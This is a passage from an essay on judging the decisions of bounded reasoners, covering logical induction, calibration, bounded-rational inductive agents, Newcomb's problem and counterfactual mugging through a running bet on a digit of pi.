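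More usefully, the prices reflect patterns before the proofs arrive. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Its running time grows enormously with its input, so the only way to prove the claim for input 50 may be to run the program, which could take until day one billion. But if the market kept pricing such claims below 95 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect $1 and buy another, gaining at least 5 cents each time. From some day onwards, the market must therefore price the nth claim close to $1 by day n, however long its proof takes. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

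Even if traders cannot predict which of the three outputs will appear, the prices of "0", "1" and "2" come to add up to about $1, because a trader could otherwise buy or sell all three at a profit. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests using such prices in games between programs that can read each other's code. Some of these programs cooperate only if they can prove within a fixed budget that the opponent will. A price on "the opponent cooperates" would give an estimated probability while the search for a proof continued.

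In the long run, today's price for a claim also matches the market's expected value for its later price. This is similar to Skyrms's condition M, which he needed to show that thinking is worthwhile when it uses no resources.

### Calibration over an endless sequence

Logical inductors are calibrated in a limited sense. Among the claims in a sequence that the market prices at about 80 cents on the day it reaches them, the fraction that is true settles at about 80%, if it settles at all. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove the stronger result that no efficient rule can pick out a subset of the claims on which the prices stay too high or too low by a settled amount. "Look only at digits of 1/7 whose position leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 6" is an efficient rule, so pricing all the claims about those digits at 50 cents fails the test.

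The guarantee is weaker for sequences in which the fraction of true claims never settles. Suppose the claims come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each cluster is assigned its own remote digit of pi, and all its claims are true if that digit is even and false otherwise. Each claim deserves a credence of about one-half. But if the fifth cluster is true, at least 90% of all the claims up to the end of that cluster are true, and if the sixth is then false, at least 90% are false by the end of it. A reasoner with the right credences therefore looks badly calibrated most of the time. For such sequences, the only guarantee is that the average error returns arbitrarily close to zero again and again.

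Feedback removes this difficulty. If an efficient method can find out how each earlier claim turned out before the market prices the next one, the average error converges to zero. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, the predictor sees each outcome before making its next prediction, so its calibration error vanishes on every sequence. Mathematicians seldom get such feedback, since they may have to form a view on a hundred conjectures before anyone settles the first.

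### Why one-half was reasonable for a digit of pi

To justify a credence such as one-half, we need to know what a reasoner should do when it can find no pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of claims pseudorandom with frequency p if the fraction of true claims approaches p in every subset that an efficient rule could pick out, even a rule that uses the market's own prices. They prove that the price of the nth claim on day n then approaches p as n grows. Otherwise a trader could profit. For example, if the market kept pricing the claims below p, a trader could buy them all, and its shares would pay out about p each on average, which is more than they cost.

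"Logical Induction" has an example based on the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast. The nth claim is that the digit of pi at position Ack(n, n) is a 7. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, but the fourth is a number far too long to write out, so the later claims are very hard to check. If no efficient rule can predict these digits, a logical inductor eventually gives each claim a probability of about 10%, and keeps it there until it has the resources to do better. It would likewise give the claim that the digit is odd a probability of 50%.

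The result depends on an unproved assumption about pi, which the bettor also relied on. But the result still gives a reason to prefer one-half to 90%. If a reasoner kept paying 90 cents for shares that pay $1 when such a digit is odd, anyone who noticed could sell it shares and make an average of 40 cents on each.

One can object that the digits of pi are not random, because a definition fixes every one of them, and that treating them like coin tosses seems to confuse ignorance with chance. This matters in practice. Someone who accepts ten bets on ten coins has a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing them all. If the ten bets are all on the same digit of pi, the chance of losing them all is one-half, and the bettor may not realise the digit is the same if each bet specifies it with a different formula.

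The objection applies to anyone who treats unknown digits as independent tosses without checking, but a logical inductor need not do that. Whether a sequence is pseudorandom depends on the reasoner's computing power, so a price of 50 cents on a digit being odd reflects what an efficient reasoner can predict, not a chance in the digit itself. The price changes as new theorems come in, and it must be consistent with any simple logical relation that efficient traders can find, such as two formulas always giving the same digit. Part of the problem remains, because although one-half is right for every claim in a cluster, a bettor who stakes $100 on each of 1,000 claims in it has in effect placed a single $100,000 bet.

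A bookmaker with a much faster computer may be able to predict a sequence that looks random to the bettor. The logical induction criterion protects a reasoner only against efficient traders, so a bookmaker with enough computing power to calculate every digit could beat a logical inductor for as long as the inductor was willing to bet.

### Earlier attempts to give every sentence a probability

Before logical induction, logicians had tried to assign coherent probabilities to every sentence of mathematics at once. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the formal notion of coherence they use to Haim Gaifman's 1964 work. The idea is to weight possible worlds, as in Pettigrew's norm, but only those consistent with the axioms.

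This kind of assignment allows a sensible probability between 0 and 1 for a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute. It doesn't help with the pi bet, because it still gives "odd" a probability of zero, as if the agent had already worked out everything the axioms prove.

In 2012 Abram Demski published an algorithm whose credences become coherent in the limit, but they can take almost any values before then. Until a reasoner runs a program, it could be 100% sure that the program outputs 0 and also 100% sure that it outputs 1, and still become coherent afterwards. The main advance in logical induction is that the credences come to respect relations between claims, such as the fact that these two can't both be true, before the program has run.

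Another attractive condition, also due to Gaifman, concerns general claims such as Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. As a reasoner sees more and more cases confirmed, approaching all of them, its credence in the general claim should approach 1. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues advocated this condition and defined a set of probabilities for sentences. Will Sawin and Demski then showed that no algorithm can approximate those probabilities, or any others that meet Gaifman's condition, satisfy a weak form of coherence and never become certain without proof.

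Logical inductors don't satisfy Gaifman's condition. If a general claim is true but the axioms don't imply it, a logical inductor can become confident about each case in turn without becoming certain of the claim itself. That seems acceptable for our purposes, because a bettor usually needs a probability for a particular case.

### What the criterion cannot tell a judge

The guarantees hold only in the long run. We can change a logical inductor's prices in any way on finitely many days, and it will still satisfy the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to zero on day 23. A trader can win only a limited amount from one day of bad prices, and unlimited gains require mistakes that never stop. So if the bettor placed the pi bet on day 23 with a credence of 90% in "odd", we cannot use the criterion to fault that credence, which limits its use for judging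 a single choice.

We also can't simply wait for the long run. The proof that nobody exploits the algorithm limits trader number k, with budget b, to gains of at most 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars after it joins. That limit is $96 for the third trader with a budget of $2, and about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars for the hundredth trader with a budget of $1. The proof therefore does not exclude an enormous number of mistakes before the prices reflect whatever pattern the hundredth trader has found.

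No version of the algorithm can fix this completely. Suppose a computable rule gave, for each claim, deadlines by which its price would pass 90 cents, 99 cents, and so on if the claim were provable. We could then determine whether any claim was provable by searching for a proof while watching for a missed deadline, since the price of an unprovable claim settles below $1 and would eventually miss one. But no program can determine, for every claim of arithmetic, whether a proof exists, so there is no such rule.

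The algorithm is also far too slow to use, since it searches through lists of prices by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use", and present theirs as an ideal from which others might derive practical methods. The algorithm also has no method for choosing which claims to work on. Someone who cares only about Goldbach's conjecture can't direct it to work on that, so it doesn't help in deciding whether a calculation is worth the resources it uses.

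A judge can still check a finite set of credences for mistakes. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a way to do this for language models. Given a set of claims whose logical relations are known, it measures the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee by trading at the model's credences, with no more than one share bought or sold in total. Each share pays $1 if its claim is true. If a reasoner gives "odd" 50% and "even" 60%, the bookmaker can sell it half a share of each for 55 cents in total and pay out 50 cents whichever is true, for a certain profit of 5 cents. The proposal also requires the same credence for every wording of a question. A reasoner who gives "odd" 45% in one wording and 55% in another is open to the same 5-cent loss.

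A bettor who gives "odd" 90% and "even" 10% passes this test, because those credences are coherent. To fault the credences, the judge has to ask what the bettor knew that set this digit apart from the others. Garrabrant and colleagues say they would be suspicious of anyone who was almost sure, without a reason, that a very remote digit of pi was a 9. The bettor could have calculated a few thousand earlier digits in seconds and seen that about half were odd. Unless the bettor had evidence that this digit was different, that frequency was the best guide available, and the bettor ignored it by giving "odd" 90%.

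## Judging one decision or a record of many

The evidence against the 90% credence came from earlier digits, about half of which were odd, as the bettor could have checked. Without other digits for comparison, a judge would have had little evidence. Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, takes a more radical view. He thinks that while an agent is still learning to reason, we can assess only whether it improves over time, not whether it got a particular decision right.

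### Demski's case against judging single decisions

A logically omniscient agent has already finished its reasoning, so we can ask whether any one of its choices was right given the evidence. A bounded agent has to learn how to reason by trying methods and seeing which work, so at any moment it may be using bad methods that it hasn't yet had reason to drop. Demski infers that we can't expect it to make any single decision correctly, on almost any understanding of "correctly". But we can expect it to improve over time if it survives.

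A weaker standard would require only that the agent act sensibly given its own uncertainty, so a bettor with a credence of one-half in "odd" would have to accept the pi bet. Demski rejects this too, because the agent may not have learned what to do with its credences. A child may know that a coin is as likely to land heads as tails but not know whether risking $100 to win $150 is a good bet.

A one-shot decision is one that we judge alone, without the learning that came before it or the choices that follow. In a discussion of a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, Demski says that any behaviour is reasonable in a pure one-shot case, because the agent has had no chance to learn. That would excuse the bettor who gave "odd" a 90% probability, and also one who refused to risk a dollar on the digit for a chance to win a million.

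But hardly any real agent is in that position. Demski himself points out that agents don't appear from nowhere, face one problem and vanish. Evolution or a designer shaped them, and he sees no difference in principle between that shaping and the agent's own thinking ahead. The pi bettor had been to school and had probably made many choices involving money. Even for an agent with no history, "reasonable" seems the wrong word, because the term doesn't apply to behaviour when there is no standard the agent could have met.

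### Wentworth's cat

John Wentworth, who also works on the theory of agents, replied that we should understand one-shot agency first. He agreed that a full theory must eventually cover learning, but argued that people recognised that cats pursue goals, and worked out some of what cats want and can learn, long before anyone knew about evolution. Cats learn a little, have limited lifespans and never settle into optimal behaviour, so a theory of long-run improvement describes them poorly. He also thought it would be easier to study the processes that produce effective agents once we know what an effective agent looks like.

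Demski answered that cats don't get everything right on the first try either, and that a theory of learning still lets us look at an agent at one moment. But he conceded that theories about the long run tend to avoid finite problems. He had sometimes described learning as the easy version of the subject and one-shot rationality as the hard version to tackle later.

That concession is important because anyone who loses a bet has made only finitely many bets. Wentworth's example doesn't supply the missing standard, though. If a cat misjudges a jump, we can call it a mistake without a theory of how cats learn, because we have seen that cat, or other cats, make similar jumps. We still seem to need more than one jump to make that judgment.

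Some researchers still favour judging decisions one at a time. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) suggests that we may need to judge an AI agent's decision by the information, time and resources available when the agent made it. On this view, an agent acted correctly if its choice was reasonable given its knowledge and abilities. We have been using a similar standard for the pi bet, but it doesn't specify which decisions are reasonable. To say that a 50% credence in "odd" is reasonable and 90% is not, we had to look at other digits.

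### A criterion for a series of decisions

Demski later worked with Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer on a theory of rational choice for agents that learn over many decisions. They say that no theory can tell us in practice at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture, or how best to spend ten hours of computing on any given problem. This may be because, on any single question, a program that just prints the right answer beats every method that works the answer out, so looking for the best method for one question doesn't lead to a useful one. They instead require the agent to learn to choose well in the long run. For example, it doesn't have to value remote digits of pi correctly "out-of-the-box", but it must eventually learn to do so.

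In each of a series of rounds, the agent chooses from a finite list of options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns the rewards the other options would have given. It estimates the reward it will get, and it tries to maximise only the current round's reward.

The agent considers a set of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option in each round and promise a reward for taking it. The set might contain every program that runs within a certain time limit. The criterion uses these definitions:

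- **Overestimation:** the agent's estimates minus its rewards, added up over all rounds so far. An agent does not overestimate if, as the rounds go on, the average per round approaches zero or stays below it.
- **Rejection:** the agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate.
- **Test:** a round can count as a test of a hypothesis only if the agent took the option it recommended.
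- **Record:** a hypothesis's rewards minus its promises, added up over its tests.
- **Coverage:** the agent covers a hypothesis if it rejects it only finitely many times, or if the hypothesis's record in the rounds of rejection falls without limit.

A boundedly rational inductive agent is one that does not overestimate and that covers every hypothesis in the set.

Neither requirement is enough alone. An agent could always take the worst option and avoid overestimating by keeping its estimates low. An agent that always estimated the maximum reward would never have to test a hypothesis, because none could promise more. Together, the requirements force the agent to raise its estimates to what the reliable hypotheses promise and to earn rewards that match those estimates.

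### A sure $20 or the pi bet

Suppose each round offers a choice between a sure $20 and our usual bet on a new remote digit of pi. On the theory's scale, losing $100 counts as 0 and winning $150 as 1, so the $20 is worth 0.48 and the bet averages 0.5. We can keep the amounts in dollars and consider three hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Recommends | Promises | Average result of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
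| Cautious | The sure $20 | $20 | Exactly as promised |
| Modest | The bet | $24 | $1 better than promised |
| Boastful | The bet | $60 | $35 worse than promised |

The cautious hypothesis's promise always holds, so its record stays at zero and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round onwards, the agent must therefore estimate at least $20. Since it can't keep overestimating, its average income must eventually reach at least $20 a round.

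The modest hypothesis does better than it promises, as long as the rounds in which the agent tests it are unrelated to whether the digit is odd. That is a fair assumption if the agent can't predict the digits. The hypothesis's record then keeps rising, so the agent must eventually estimate at least $24. The same argument applies to promises of $24.90, $24.99 and so on, so the estimate rises to $25 in the limit. Without predicting digits, the agent can average $25 only by taking the bet so often that the fraction of rounds in which it takes the $20 approaches zero.

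The agent can go on rejecting the boastful hypothesis forever, but only if it keeps testing it and the record keeps getting worse.

The verdict changes if the bets are on successive digits of 1/7, which are easy to calculate. A quick program can recommend the bet when the digit is odd and the $20 when it is even, and correctly predict each payoff. Following its recommendations earns an average of $85 a round. An agent that kept taking the bet every time without calculating the digits would fail the criterion, even though it would do no worse than the bettor on pi.

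### What the theorems guarantee

Oesterheld and his co-authors prove that these examples are instances of general results. If an efficient program can pick out an option in each round and guarantee a minimum payoff for it, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of those minimums. They prove similar results for two kinds of gamble:

- If the payoffs are truly random and independent, and an efficient program can calculate their means, the agent's average reward comes to match or exceed the average of those means.
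- The same is true if a calculation fixes the payoffs but nobody with the agent's computing time can pick out rounds in which they average more or less than expected.

So the same standard applies to a series of coin bets and a series of bets on hard-to-compute digits of pi, although the digits follow from what the agent already knows. In both, the agent must learn to value each bet at $25, and it can then lose any particular bet through bad luck. The result for digits depends on the unproved assumption that they have no pattern the agent could exploit.

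Another theorem shows that agents meeting the criterion exist, and its proof constructs one with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder and adopts that bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance that adds up to an unlimited amount over time, while the total allowance paid to all hypotheses per round shrinks towards zero.

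In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld explains that the allowance is needed so that the agent can retry a hypothesis with a terrible record, which may only have had bad luck. The agent therefore has to account for luck when it judges its own methods, just as an outside judge does when judging the agent.

The auction needs little computation beyond running the hypotheses, unlike the logical inductor's slow search for prices. But the theory shows that any such agent must use slightly more time than its hypotheses. Otherwise, a hypothesis could simulate the agent, promise the maximum reward and always recommend an option that the agent was not going to take. The agent would then keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it.

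### How much 1,000 rounds can show

Over 1,000 rounds, always betting on pi earns $25,000 on average, and always taking the sure money earns $20,000. Each bet has a standard deviation of $125, so 1,000 bets have a standard deviation of $125 × √1,000, or about $3,950. Betting is the better policy, but it earns less than the sure money if fewer than 480 of the digits are odd, which happens about one time in ten.

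| Rounds | Chance that always betting earns less than always taking $20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 100 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 33,000 |

Bringing the chance down to 1% takes roughly 3,400 rounds. Someone who judges a record by its total is still judging by results and can mistake bad luck for a bad decision, though less often.

The agent's choices can show a judge more than its income does. Suppose an agent takes the $20 in 300 of the first 400 rounds but in only ten of the last 600, so it has clearly changed its policy. A judge who looked only at the money would probably miss the improvement, because the 310 cautious choices cost only $1,550 in expectation ($5 each), while luck in the other 690 rounds has a standard deviation of about $3,300.

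In this example, a judge also has better evidence than the record. The bet is worth more than $20 if more than 48% of digits are odd. A computer can easily calculate the first million digits of pi, and if about half are odd, that is much stronger evidence of the bet's value than 1,000 wins and losses. Records are most useful when the judge has no such check, as with a doctor's diagnoses or an investor's hunches.

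The verdict also depends on what the judge compares the record with. Someone who knew every digit in advance would have taken the bet when the digit was odd and the $20 when it was even, for a total of about $85,000. Holding the agent to that figure would apply the outcome standard again. Filan makes the same point about lotteries, where anyone could pick the winning numbers in retrospect.

A more common standard in research on learning is regret, the amount by which the agent fell short of the best single adviser. Oesterheld imagines someone who knows nothing about chess taking advice from ten people, one of whom is a grandmaster. A sensible learner should end up doing at least as well as the grandmaster. The average regret per round should approach zero, though regret doesn't have to be zero after 1,000 rounds.

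Regret has a flaw of its own, because it counts what the options not taken would have paid. The machine described earlier predicts which of two boxes the agent will take and puts $100 in the other. An agent that alternates between the boxes wins nothing, and the left box holds the money half the time. Regret counts that money as lost by not always choosing left, even though the machine would always have put the money on the right if the agent had done so. This is one reason Oesterheld and his co-authors compare rewards with promises and leave out what might have been. In the pi bet, regret doesn't have this problem, because the digit doesn't depend on the choice.

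### A thousand rounds may still be too few

All the guarantees of the criterion for boundedly rational inductive agents are about the limit, a weakness it shares with the logical induction criterion. An agent that behaves foolishly for 1,000 rounds and sensibly ever after still satisfies it, so we can't use it to fault a record of 1,000 decisions, just as we can't use it to fault a single decision. If the criterion were our only standard, Demski's claim about one-shot cases would therefore seem to excuse any finite run of bad decisions too.

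Learning can be very slow in the auction. In one example allowance from the theory, the hypothesis at position i on the list receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. A hypothesis needs more than 0.48 to outbid the cautious one. If the allowance is its only income, the second hypothesis on the list has enough after four rounds, the fifth after about 91,000 and the tenth after about 4 × 10²⁰. So if the first hypothesis to recommend the bet is fifth on the list, the agent will take the $20 in all 1,000 rounds.

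Oesterheld told Filan that if a designer set larger allowances, the agent would find the good hypothesis sooner but spend more rounds following bad ones. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes a related criticism of logical induction, that it gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. Without such estimates, a judge can't say from the theory alone that an agent should have learned by now.

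A judge can compare how quickly a real agent learns with how quickly others do. If most people who repeatedly choose between the sure $20 and the bet work out which is better within 20 rounds, someone who hasn't after 1,000 is learning badly. This standard is rough and assumes that the others had similar experience and computing power, but it applies to finite records.

### Which decisions belong in one record

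A judge also has to decide which decisions to count. The pi bettor's record could include only bets on digits of pi, all bets on mathematics, or every choice the bettor has made about money. Someone might do well on one of these sets of decisions and badly on another.

In an appendix to their theory, Oesterheld and his co-authors show how a badly chosen record can mislead. Suppose that each day an agent can take one of several sums of money. The first method always takes the largest sum. The second takes the smallest sum above $50 if there is one, and otherwise the largest. On any given day, the first method does at least as well as the second. But suppose the agent uses the first mostly on days when no sum exceeds $50, and the second on days when the sums are $60 and $90. The first might then average $40 and the second $60, which would give the worse method the better record.

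For the same reason, a surgeon who accepts the sickest patients may lose more patients than a less skilful colleague. Ideally the judge would compare the two methods on decisions that are alike in every relevant respect, but we often don't know which respects are relevant. Any fixed rule about when to test each method will give a biased comparison on some series of decisions.

One remedy is to assign methods at random, as in a clinical trial. Another is to compare each method's results with what it was expected to earn on that particular day. The first method is expected to earn $90 when $90 is available and $40 when $40 is the most available, and it earns the expected amount in both cases. A judge could likewise compare how many of a surgeon's patients died with the number expected for patients that ill, although this requires good estimates.

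Oesterheld told Filan that a hypothesis can also specialise, and might bid only once in 10,000 rounds, on some rare kind of decision. If it keeps its promises there, the agent's estimates for those decisions must eventually be at least as high as the rewards it promises. But the criterion compares the agent's estimates with its rewards only on average over all rounds, so an agent can satisfy it while choosing badly every time on a class of decisions that keeps coming up but grows ever rarer. A judge who cares about that class has to assess the agent's record on it separately.

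A judge with a finite record has to choose the class before looking at the results. If a judge divides 1,000 pi bets into ten blocks of 100, there is about a 97% chance that at least one block earned less than the sure money would have, even if the agent made the right choice every time. A judge who chooses a block after seeing the results can therefore almost always find a bad run.

Demski ran into a version of the problem when he proposed an agent that would choose strategies by their average performance so far. He later realized that the agent's choices depended on which problems its trainers had given it earlier, so most of the difficulty had moved to choosing those problems.

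### Choices that cannot be repeated

Many important choices come only once, such as whether to have a particular operation or sell the family business. A record can still help us judge them, because an agent can learn about a choice it has never faced by watching others or listening to people who have proved trustworthy. Demski accepts both as ways of learning.

An agent can also learn by thinking. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess can play through many games in their head before facing an opponent. Demski suggests that a capable agent similarly works on related problems before it meets the real one, so it has already made many attempts by its first real one. The pi bettor could have practised by guessing digits that are already published and pretending to bet on them.

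When a choice is the first of its kind, a judge can ask whether the agent had relevant practice available and used it. This works well for the pi bet, because one remote digit is much like another. It works less well for a decision such as whether to start a war, because each earlier case differs in ways that may matter and people disagree about which comparison to make. The verdict is less reliable when the comparison is poor, and some choices may be so unusual that the judge can say little beyond whether the agent overlooked an obvious consideration.

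### Errors that end the record

An agent can learn from its mistakes only if it survives them. Demski's condition that nothing kills the agent excludes some of the decisions we most want to judge.

The criterion makes this worse by requiring the agent to keep testing hypotheses that promise more than the agent expects. Unlike a prediction, advice often can't be checked without acting on it. Oesterheld gives the example of a friend telling him to exercise more. If he ignores the advice, he never learns whether it was right. He told Filan that an agent in his theory will sometimes follow a disastrous hypothesis because the agent has no other way to test it. A logical inductor can test a trader by giving it a tiny sum, but an agent usually can't scale down a decision in the same way.

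If each test of a reckless method carries a 5% chance of ruin, more than half of the agents that test it 14 times will be ruined. If the tests never stop, ruin is practically certain. The theory avoids this result only by assuming that the rounds continue whatever the agent does.

A second problem is that it considers only the current round. If one option pays $150 for certain but ends the game, an agent that cares only about this round should prefer it to the pi bet. With 999 rounds left, each worth $25 on average, that agent would give up $24,975 in expected income for an extra $125 now. Oesterheld suggests treating a series of choices as one decision, or having hypotheses estimate future rewards as well, but he says he has not analysed the second idea in great detail.

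Judging the agent's whole program, as Russell and Subramanian propose, looks more promising for choices that could be fatal. A designer can estimate beforehand how likely a program is to end in ruin, and count that as a heavy loss. But Oesterheld and his co-authors point out that such programs are generally hard to design, whereas their own agents are easy to construct but behave sensibly only in the long run. Sensible behavior in the long run is little help when a single mistake could be fatal, so in those cases it seems better to judge the agent by the precautions it took.

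Records can also make reckless agents look good, because the ones that failed are no longer around to be judged. If a thousand people stake everything on our coin bet in every round, about one of them will still be betting after ten rounds, with a fortune and a perfect record. A judge who compares only the people still betting will conclude that staking everything is the best policy.

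## Choosing the moment whose knowledge counts

Every verdict so far has depended on what the agent knew when it acted. That moment is the natural choice for a bet on a coin toss or a digit of pi, because nobody had done anything beforehand that depended on how the bettor would choose. But if someone predicts the agent's choice and acts on the prediction, it may be better to judge the agent by what was known at an earlier moment.

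### A loss the agent expected

The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which Eliezer Yudkowsky describes in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. A being called Omega sets out two boxes and leaves. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. A person can take both boxes or only box B. Omega put $1 million in box B if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that they would take both.

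Suppose Omega's predictions are right 99% of the time. On average, people who take only box B (one-boxers) receive 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and people who take both boxes (two-boxers) receive $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000.

The argument for taking both boxes is that Omega has already gone, so taking box A as well adds $1,000 whatever is in box B. According to Yudkowsky, most decision theorists accept this argument. It belongs to causal decision theory, the view that an agent should judge each option by what it would cause. One-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so rational. Two-boxers answer that it isn't their fault if Omega rewards people with irrational dispositions.

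This differs from the excuse of the bettor who lost the coin toss, though the two sound alike. The bettor expected to gain $25 and did worse than they had reason to expect, whereas a two-boxer who finds box B empty got the expected result, since they knew it was 99% likely to be empty. If anyone was unlucky, it was the 1% of one-boxers who got nothing.

So two-boxers can't blame bad luck and have to argue that nothing better was available to them. Yudkowsky quotes a version of this reply by the causal decision theorist James Joyce, in which Rachel took the $1,000 and Irene refused it. Rachel says that the predictor knew she was the type who takes the money, so $1,000 was the most she could get whatever she did. She can wish she were Irene's type, and so had Irene's options, without approving of Irene's choice. Similarly, a chess player who takes over a lost position can play it perfectly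 and still lose.

Yudkowsky replies that Omega rewards a choice, not anyone's genes or style of reasoning, and that Rachel could have made that choice as easily as Irene did. He thinks nobody should claim to be more rational than someone whose choice they envy. Rachel can answer that Omega had already filled the boxes or left one empty by the time she could choose.

Causal decision theorists agree with one-boxers that anyone who can bind themselves before the prediction to take only box B should do so, because this would cause Omega to put the million in it. Suppose Omega makes its prediction on Monday and Rachel chooses on Tuesday. The best plan on Monday morning is to take one box, but by causal reasoning the best act on Tuesday is to take two, even though all she has learned in between is that the prediction has been made.

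In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe two identical copies of a program playing a prisoner's dilemma. Each copy scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 3 and the other scores 0. A programmer who can alter one copy after the copying should make it defect. A programmer who writes the program before the copying should make it cooperate, because both copies will do the same thing. Soares and Fallenstein think a program already in the game should cooperate too.

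These problems don't require a perfect predictor. Against an opponent that makes the same choice as the agent 90% of the time, cooperators average 1.8 and defectors average 1.2. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers do better on average than two-boxers whenever Omega is right more than 50.05% of the time.

### When both boxes are transparent

In another version, box B is transparent too, so the agent can see whether the million is there before choosing.

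| What is in box B | Take only box B | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Nothing | $0 | $1,000 |

Wolfgang Schwarz discusses this version in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which examines a theory that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in a paper he had refereed. Roughly, under this theory, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever someone runs or predicts it. This means an agent who sees the million should leave the $1,000, because agents who would take the $1,000 usually find box B empty.

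Yudkowsky and Soares supported their theory by noting that such agents end up richer. Schwarz objects that this depends on how we measure success. If we compare people who see the same thing in box B, those who take both boxes always get $1,000 more. One-boxers are richer on average only because most of them find a full box. By this reasoning, comparing the two groups' average wealth is like comparing surgeons' results without considering how ill their patients were.

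The comparison with surgeons isn't exact, because one-boxers find full boxes as a result of how they choose, while surgeons don't usually get healthier patients as a reward for how they operate. Schwarz accepts that an engineer building an agent for high lifetime earnings should take this into account. But he points out that the engineer could also face a world in which someone punishes users of functional decision theory. An engineer might also get the benefits by changing what the agent cares about. For example, an agent proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse blackmail without any new theory of choice.

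He also gives a case in which following functional decision theory makes someone's life worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed the theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. Under the theory, he should therefore have children, even though he already exists.

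In a comment under his post, Schwarz says that average success across a population is the wrong test of a decision theory. He would compare how well theories do across many decision problems, however those problems arose, but admits that he can't prove his test is better. His test takes what the agent sees as given, which amounts to judging from the moment of acting, while comparing average wealth amounts to judging from before the prediction. Using either test therefore means already having chosen which moment counts, so neither can settle that question.

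### Paying after the bet is lost

Demski made his remark about one-shot decisions while discussing counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which the agent knows before choosing that it has lost the coin toss. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega explains the rules and asks for the $100.

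In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, Slepnev considers a version with a logical coin, a mathematical fact that serves as a coin flip because nobody involved has calculated it yet. He credits the problem behind it to Wei Dai. The agent receives $10,000 if the millionth digit of pi is odd, provided it would pay $100 if the digit is even. It has to settle how it will decide before it can calculate the digit, but it will be able to calculate it by the time Omega asks for money.

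Before calculating the digit, the agent gives "odd" a credence of one-half, so being an agent that pays is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. If it then calculates the digit and finds that it is even, paying is now a sure loss of $100.

Slepnev shows that being willing to pay is equivalent to accepting a bet:

1. An AI has to write a successor program that will face this problem. The AI can't calculate the digit, but its successor will be able to.
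2. The only thing the AI has to settle is whether the successor pays when asked.
3. Choosing "pay" has the same consequences for the AI as accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
4. An AI that is willing to bet on unknown digits at these odds will therefore write a successor that pays, even after the successor has proved that the digit is even.

The successor that pays is in much the same position as our pi bettor, who also handed over $100 because a digit was even. Each accepted a gamble that was favourable given the credences available beforehand, and each lost. But the pi bettor had already placed the bet when they learned the digit, while the successor could still keep the money. The successor makes a mistake if we judge it by what it knows when it pays, but it made a good bet and had bad luck if we judge it by what the AI knew when it wrote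 the program.

More thinking can hurt an agent in this problem. An agent that always acts on its latest calculations will refuse to pay once it finds that the digit is even. Omega predicts this, so the agent gets nothing if the digit is odd, and its expected gain is $0. An agent too slow to calculate the digit would pay, and its expected gain would be $4,950. Good's theorem that free information never lowers expected utility doesn't apply, because Omega's payment depends on how the agent would use the information. The agent can still calculate the digit safely if the result doesn't affect whether it pays.

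### What the agent would have done if pi were different

If the coin in an ordinary counterfactual mugging lands heads, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done on tails. It could simulate the agent and show it a coin that landed tails. This is harder with a digit of pi. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even, but an agent that calculates correctly could never verify that. One reader of Slepnev's post concluded that the logical version is not well defined.

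Schwarz raises a similar problem for functional decision theory, which asks the agent to suppose that a mathematical function had an output it doesn't have. In standard logic, a falsehood implies every statement. If we reason from the supposition that way and the digit is odd, then "if the digit were even, the agent would pay" and "if the digit were even, the agent would refuse" are both true.

One suggestion in the discussion of Slepnev's post, which Slepnev welcomed, was that Omega should compare the lengths of proofs. Suppose the agent's code tells it to pay whenever Omega asks. Then there is a short proof that the agent pays if the digit is even, because the proof doesn't depend on the digit. To prove that the agent refuses if the digit is even, someone would have to calculate that the digit is odd and then derive the refusal from the contradiction. That proof is much longer, so Omega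 should treat the agent as one that pays.

Another reader objected that some digits might have very short proofs, in which case the rule could penalise an agent for something it can't control. A possible answer is that a fact can serve as a logical coin only if it is much harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. Nobody would accept a gamble on whether 1 equals 1, so an agent that refuses to pay in that case isn't breaking an agreement it would have made.

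### The case for updateless choice

An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best from an earlier state of information, even after learning more. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. An agent that follows it pays in counterfactual mugging, because paying was the best policy before the coin landed.

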